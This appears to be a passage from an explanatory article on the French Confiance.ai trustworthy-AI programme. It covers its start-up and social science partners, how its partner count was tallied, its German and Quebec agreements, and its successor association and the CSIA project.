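The July 2021 call attracted 44 candidates. On 16 December the programme announced the twelve winners, which joined in January 2022 and shared €1.2 million, an average of €100,000 each. The individual amounts probably varied, since the selection committee considered how much each candidate had requested.

The sum was less than 3 per cent of the programme's €45 million. At about €150,000 per year of work, a rate estimated from the programme's overall figures, the average grant would have paid for eight months of one person's time. The companies could also test and improve their products on the founders' use cases, which may have been worth more to them than the money.

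The table follows the descriptions in *Confiance.ai dévoile les 12 start-up et PME innovantes lauréates*.

| Company | What it brought |
|---|---|
| Cervval | Synthetic data sets that include rare cases |
| Golaem | Digital characters for virtual scenes, including a self-driving use case |
| OKTAL-SE | Physically realistic simulated sensor data |
| Jolibrain | JoliGAN, software that converts data from one setting to another, such as from simulated to real |
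| AzurIA | AI for low-power hardware close to the sensor |
| Datakalab | Image processing on embedded devices with less computing power |
| MyDataModels | Very light models that learn from small data sets |
| Kereval | Testing of machine-learning systems without access to their internal workings |
| AIvidence | Explanations of how a model behaves across a region of its data |
| Quantmetry | Measurement of a model's uncertainty, for example with its open-source library MAPIE |
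| AI Redefined | Cogment, a platform on which people and AI systems learn together |
| Simsoft-Industry | Spix, a voice assistant, used to study how technicians come to trust AI at their workstations |

Four of the twelve worked on artificial or converted data, which suited the founders' needs. Air Liquide, for example, had too few pictures of gas bottles at night or in the rain. Kereval's approach also suited carmakers, which buy smart cameras without seeing the code.

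In October 2021 the partners said they expected a dozen French companies, but AI Redefined is based in Montreal. They were also considering a second call for start-ups, but there is no sign that it took place.

### Four social science projects

The 2022 call approached the laboratory call's three themes from the side of the humanities and social sciences. The steering committee approved four of the eleven proposals, which ActuIA describes as follows:

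- Benoit Leblanc of ENSC, working with ONERA and the Cognition Institute, proposed experiments on how far people trust an AI system when they use it.
- Enrico Panaï of EM Lyon and Laurence Devillers of LISN-CNRS planned to map the "moral situation" in each use case. This meant working out where an action takes place and whether the moral question concerns an individual, an organisation, society or the interface between person and machine.
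- Marion Ho-Dac of the Université d'Artois and colleagues, with the AITI Institute, studied how to build respect for EU values into AI systems, including the Charter of Fundamental Rights.
- Arnaud Latil of SCAI and colleagues looked at the legal messages that producers display in an AI system's interface, and how these affect trust.

Most of these projects were meant to last only a few months. They could lead to a thesis or postdoc if the programme needed one, but it is not known whether any did.

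### Partners who came by other routes

Some organisations joined outside the three calls. In October 2021 the partners named Apsys, LNE, Numalis and ONERA as contributors of "expertise and technologies", but did not explain how they had been chosen or paid. Apsys was an Airbus subsidiary specialising in safety and risk. LNE is France's national metrology and testing laboratory, and Numalis makes tools for checking neural networks. ONERA had also won a place through the laboratory call, and it took part in the social science project.

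ANITI, the Toulouse AI institute, signed a strategic partnership with Confiance.ai in September 2022. ANITI had about 200 researchers from the region's universities, engineering schools and research bodies, and focused on fundamental research. According to *Le programme Confiance.ai et ANITI signent un partenariat stratégique* (2022), Confiance.ai would develop ANITI's findings further and test them on industrial use cases.

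The first topics included explaining the results of machine learning, detecting anomalies, and hybrid AI, which combines learning from data with logical rules. Holders of ANITI's research chairs were to work on each topic. Before the 2022 agreement, the two sides had worked together on robustness and fairness in 2021, the year the Institut de mathématiques de Toulouse joined. The announcement does not mention funding.

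### Why the number of partners varies

Published totals range from about 40 partners to more than 60. The programme did grow, but careless counting explains much of the difference.

In October 2021 the partners predicted that there would be more than 40 of them by the end of the year. The thirteen founders, eleven laboratories and four other organisations named at the time, plus the twelve start-ups, add up to 40. Without duplicates the total is 38, because ONERA is on two of those lists and KAIROS belongs to Inria, a founder. The partners gave the four other organisations only as examples, so a few unnamed ones may account for the difference.

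ANITI and the social science teams then joined in 2022, bringing the total to 43 if each team counts as one partner, or 46 if every new institution in the teams counts separately. Both figures roughly match the "close to 50" in Euro Security's *Confiance.ai and VDE join forces to create the future franco-german label* (2022) and the "nearly fifty" that IRT SystemX gave in March 2024.

The ANITI announcement mentions 50 partners at the beginning of its text and about forty at the end, where the press office had reused its standard description of the programme from the previous year. The German technology organisation VDE wrote that the thirteen founders were taking part "along with 50 other start-ups and SMEs". That would make 63 partners, which is almost certainly a misunderstanding, because the joint announcement gives close to 50 for the whole group. The best estimate is nearly fifty partners,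 including the thirteen founders and about 35 associated partners.

### Agreements with Germany and Quebec

Confiance.ai also made agreements with organisations abroad that did not join the programme. In October 2022 it announced a memorandum of cooperation with a German group led by VDE. The group's ten other participants were Bosch, Siemens, SAP, BASF, TÜV SÜD, the Technical University of Darmstadt, the technology assessment institute ITAS at KIT, iRights.Lab, the Ferdinand-Steinbeis-Institut and the ethics centre of the University of Tübingen.

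The two sides wanted to create a Franco-German label for trustworthy AI in 2023. They planned to agree on the qualities a trustworthy system needs, such as transparency, fairness and robustness, and how to measure them. Sebastian Hallensleben of VDE said that agreeing on principles was quite straightforward but putting them into practice was the big challenge. IRT SystemX still described the label as a future one in March 2024, and there is no evidence that anyone has issued it.

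The work on labels later moved to a wider group, the AI Trust Alliance, which includes the engineers' association IEEE. The alliance wants to agree on a common AI Trust Label, according to *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the research programme Responsible AI UK and the association that succeeded Confiance.ai.

The 2024 memorandum with Quebec concerned a similar programme called Confiance IA, in which companies from different industries develop methods together before they compete on products. The Computer Research Institute of Montreal (CRIM) is its trustee. The French and Quebec programmes had already worked together for more than a year and hoped to share use cases, methods and tools. Bosch, Siemens and the companies in Quebec were linked to Confiance.ai only through one of its partners, so they should not be included in the count of nearly fifty.

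### From a planned foundation to an association in Brussels

In March 2024 the partners announced that they would create a foundation to maintain the programme's method and tools, with members from several countries. In February 2025, during the AI summit in Paris, the French government presented the European Trustworthy AI Foundation as one of the results of a state innovation scheme. France 2030 (2025) lists eight organisations that helped to create it:

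- VDE and the AI research centre DFKI, from Germany
- CRIM, from Canada
- Simula Research Laboratory, from Norway
- ICCS, an institute of the National Technical University of Athens
- Responsible AI UK
- the Ethical AI Governance Group, from the United States
- Positive.ai, from France

VDE and CRIM already had ties to Confiance.ai through the German and Quebec partnerships. None of the thirteen founders is on the list, presumably because the government wanted to show how international the project had become.

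In September 2025 the organisation changed its legal form and became the European Trustworthy AI Association, an international non-profit association based in Brussels. On 16 September it held a summit in the tradition of the programme's annual Confiance.ai Day. Université Paris-Saclay's *Trustworthy AI Summit* still attributed the summit to the "Trustworthy AI Foundation". No reason for the change has been published. One possible explanation is that the partners wanted an organisation that companies and laboratories could join, and a Belgian foundation has no members in the legal sense.

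Air Liquide, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria, SystemX and Thales led a one-year preparatory phase, according to the European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025). With support from France 2030, the group worked out how membership would operate and published about 30 open-source software releases during that year. If the phase ended in September 2025, it began just as the programme's research finished, with little or no gap.

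These six were very probably founding members of the association. IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI* states that the institute co-founded it with "major industrial players", but does not name them. No official list of founding members has been found, and the eight organisations in the government's announcement may also count as founding members.

Even less is known about the board. *European Trustworthy AI Association*, a profile on the events site b2match, mentions a president but omits the person's name. Bertrand Braunschweig, the former scientific coordinator of Confiance.ai, contributed to the 2025 white paper, as did Karla Quintero and Nicolas Rebierre. The paper's list of participants gives SystemX as the employer of all three, so SystemX staff seem to have remained important in the association's work.

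In November 2025 the association reported that more than 30 organisations had joined. They included research laboratories in eight countries, among them France, Germany, Norway, Greece and Canada, and companies in defence, services, education and certification. It did not name them in that report. It planned to recruit more members in 2026, but no later figure is available.

The association started with more than 130 guidelines and 50 engineering tools from Confiance.ai. Members share the cost of maintaining them and can get training and expert support. In the original programme, by contrast, the state and the founders paid for the research, and the associated partners received money for their contributions.

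### The CSIA project

The association maintains the existing tools, but its members also need new research, particularly on generative AI, which Confiance.ai had mostly not covered. In June 2026, IRT SystemX announced CSIA (from the French for "Trust in AI Systems"), a 48-month project on generative and hybrid AI. Its results are meant to add to the association's collection.

The project started with nine partners. Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales were industrial founders of Confiance.ai, SystemX was also a founder, and ONERA was an associated partner. The other three, Paris-Saclay University and the companies Octopize and Safenai, were not on the earlier programme's published lists.

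Safenai is linked to the programme through Julien Chiaroni, who once directed the Grand Défi for the state and appears under the company's name in the 2025 white paper. ActuIA reported in April 2025 that a start-up from the programme would sell software for managing AI components. Safenai could be that company, but no source confirms it.

The partners plan to test their methods on about ten use cases. In one, a chatbot will answer questions about past flights, and the researchers will assess how far users can trust its answers. Another system will help air traffic controllers allocate runways and put flights in order. A third will suggest routes for ships, using software that learns by trial and error. The partners also want to adapt the Confiance.ai method to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which SystemX expected to apply from August 2027.

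CSIA is open to other organisations, but none are known to have joined later. Its short list of partners does not reliably show who still takes part in the wider collaboration. Air Liquide, for example, helped lead the preparation of the association but is not listed. The table shows what is publicly known about each founder after the programme's research ended in 2024.

| Founding partner | Led the association's preparation | Joined CSIA at launch | Other activity |
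|---|---|---|---|
| Air Liquide | Yes | No | |
| Airbus | No | No | Its subsidiary Airbus Protect offers tools for complying with regulations |
| Atos | No | No | |
| Naval Group | Yes | Yes | |
| Renault | No | No | Its weld inspection problem became a public competition |
| Safran | Yes | Yes | |
| Sopra Steria | Yes | Yes | Offers services for putting trustworthy AI into industrial use |
| Thales | Yes | Yes | |
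| Valeo | No | No | |
| CEA | No | No | |
| Inria | No | No | |
| IRT Saint Exupéry | No | No | |
| SystemX | Yes | Yes | Runs a master's course in trustworthy AI with CentraleSupélec |

The European Trustworthy AI Association reported more than a thousand submissions to Renault's competition, and the best overall trust score rose from 30 to 85. The sponsor of such a competition chooses which qualities count towards the score, so Renault could define what it needed from a trustworthy inspection system without joining a research project.

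The cells for Atos, Valeo, the CEA, Inria and IRT Saint Exupéry are empty because no later activity has been found for them. Some of the five may well belong to the association, whose unnamed members include French laboratories and industrial companies.
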